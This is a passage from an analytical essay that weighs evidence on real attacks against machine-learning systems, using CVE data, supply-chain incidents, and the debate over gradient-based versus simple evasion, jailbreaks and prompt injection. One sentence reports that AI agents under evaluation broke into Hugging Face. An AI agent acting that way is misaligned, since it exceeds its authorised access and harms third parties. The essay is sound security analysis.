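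Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend testing for both. They don't report how many findings were of each kind, and the counts would be hard to interpret anyway because the team chooses what to test. It concentrated on application security in 2021 and later shifted increasingly towards harmful content. Three of the paper's five case studies involve an attacker (two jailbreaks and the FFmpeg flaw), but the case studies are there to illustrate lessons and aren't a representative sample.

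### Attacks on machine learning software

None of this shows which weaknesses criminals use. A CVE record requires a flaw and someone to report it, but no attack. The counts by Girnus and colleagues therefore don't support their view of the recent growth of flaws in language model applications as a sign that attackers are following AI into production.

The security company Expel tracks more than 1,250 CVE records for AI products from 50 vendors and reports "exploit evidence" for 4.2% of them, or about 53. This evidence includes published demonstrations and scores that estimate the probability of an attack in the next 30 days, so 53 is not a count of flaws that criminals have used.

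The Expel article's figures for individual products are even weaker. For nine of the ten products it profiles, it reports three flaws with exploit evidence and also describes three flaws, so the first number probably shows how many Expel chose to describe. The article is best used as a list of cases to investigate.

One of those cases, the Langflow flaw CVE-2026-33017, has stronger support. Langflow is a tool for building language model applications by connecting blocks on a screen. On 25 March 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which requires evidence that attackers have used a flaw. According to Expel, one of Langflow's endpoints (addresses to which other programs send requests) ran code without checking who had sent it. Version 1.9.0 fixed this. An attacker needed no knowledge of any model, so the mechanism is conventional.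 The catalogue entry doesn't include the number of organisations attacked.

Expel's entry for LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many different language models, includes a 2026 supply-chain attack. The record, CVE-2026-33634, concerns malicious code in Trivy, a tool that scans software for known flaws. Unlike a missing login check, malicious code is itself evidence of an attacker, because it doesn't get into a program by accident. The record doesn't show how many LiteLLM users the attack harmed. Expel recommends pinning every package to an exact version and verifying signatures, which is advice that also applies to companies that don't use models.

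In December 2024, attackers exploited a flaw in how Ultralytics, a popular package of image-recognition models, published its releases, and distributed versions that secretly mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. Nguyen and colleagues recount that developers noticed the published package didn't match its source code, and that other projects that depended on it reported mining too. The attackers wanted computing power, and both the mechanism and the consequence were conventional. Machine learning was relevant mainly because people who run image models often own powerful processors.

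OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes how AI agents under evaluation at the company broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The victim's weakness isn't specific to machine learning just because the attackers were AI agents.

### Attacks that exploit what a model has learned

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), the best-known argument about what attackers do, compares research on adversarial machine learning with practice. Many published evasions use a gradient, which measures how a model's output changes with each part of its input, to find the most effective small change. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that actual attackers use simple tactics instead. Their evidence includes the 100 phishing pages mentioned earlier, some of which used stretched company logos. They have published screenshots of all 100, so others can check the descriptions.

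*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it adds little independent evidence. It does add the explanation that outsiders normally can't see such a detector's gradients or send it queries, and that the features of network traffic constrain one another, so an attacker can't change each one freely as he could with pixels.

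Bullwinkel and colleagues report that in Microsoft's tests, basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better. They also observe that jailbreaks written by hand circulate on online forums much more widely than the strings of characters that optimisation produces. This is reasonable evidence that people use jailbreaks outside laboratories, though it doesn't show how much harm the jailbreaks do.

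The absence of known gradient attacks is limited evidence that none have occurred, because a victim may not notice a successful evasion, and one who does usually can't tell how the attacker found it. If the insurer discovered the doctored photograph of the dented door, the file wouldn't show whether the garage owner had calculated the change or submitted variants until one worked.

Even if real attackers don't compute gradients, they can still use ML-specific attacks. Stretching a logo takes no mathematics, but it defeats the detector because of what the detector has learned about logos, so under the mechanism test it is as ML-specific as a carefully optimised picture. The same is true of a jailbreak that somebody copies from a forum.

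Attackers do exploit learned behaviour. The clearest evidence comes from attacks on filters and chatbots, which anyone can test repeatedly at almost no cost. It is much harder to find clear public cases of criminals using prompt injection or poisoning to cause a serious breach. EchoLeak, for example, was the work of researchers.

The difference looks larger than it is because of how attacks are recorded. A break-in through Langflow can be matched to a product, a version and a CVE identifier, so separate victims can recognise the same attack. A phishing page that gets past a filter is one of thousands, and the company that runs the filter probably deletes it and retrains. Nobody counts these evasions, so no one can say whether they outnumber break-ins.

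The documented attacks give the insurer good reason to install updates quickly and control which packages its developers download. They also give it reason to test the classifier with cropped photographs, misleading close-ups and text pasted over the picture before paying for an elaborate gradient attack. The insurer's own records may be more useful than any public count. If assessors re-examined 500 randomly chosen claims and noted how each wrong grade arose, the insurer would learn something about its own customers that no CVE record contains.

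### Samples and biases

Garcia's count of catalogued threats isn't in the table because it covers possible threats, not recorded flaws or attacks.

| Source | Sample | Result | Direction of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maugeri | About 128,000 CVE records, 2021–2025 | 1.05% conventional AI supply chain flaws, 0.52% adversarial AI | Towards conventional product flaws, but omits passwords and misconfigured servers |
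| Girnus and colleagues | 330,239 CVE records, of which 6,086 relate to AI, 2018–2025 | Half in hardware, and familiar weakness types lead | Towards conventional, because of the broad definition of AI |
| Fluency Security | CVE records for AI frameworks, 2024 | Four, all prompt injection | Towards ML-specific, because of the narrow definition |
| Moia and colleagues | 719 CVE records for 93 libraries, 2019–2024 | Just over 37% of libraries have a recorded flaw | Towards conventional, since the sample consists of libraries |
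| Nguyen and colleagues | 753 posts from 312,868 security discussions | Incompatible dependencies and unsafe file loading among the most frequent | Towards problems that developers notice in code |
| Tidjon and Khomh | 89 attack scenarios and 854 repositories | Attacks on image models in the scenarios, ordinary bugs in the repositories | Differs between the two halves |
| Foundjem and colleagues | 93 threats, 55 from research papers | Many techniques for attacking models | Towards ML-specific attacks that researchers publish |
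| Krawczyk and colleagues, citing another analysis | 500 adversarial attacks | 53.6% model, 35.2% data, 11.2% deployment | Towards ML-specific, since the data set collects adversarial attacks |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | More than 80 operations at Microsoft | Both kinds, often combined, with no tally | Towards whatever the team chose to test |
| Expel | More than 1,250 CVE records for AI products | "Exploit evidence" for 4.2% | Towards conventional product flaws, and overstates confirmed attacks |
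| Apruzzese and colleagues | Research papers and real cases, including 100 phishing pages | Attackers use simple tactics | Towards evasions crude enough for a person to recognise |
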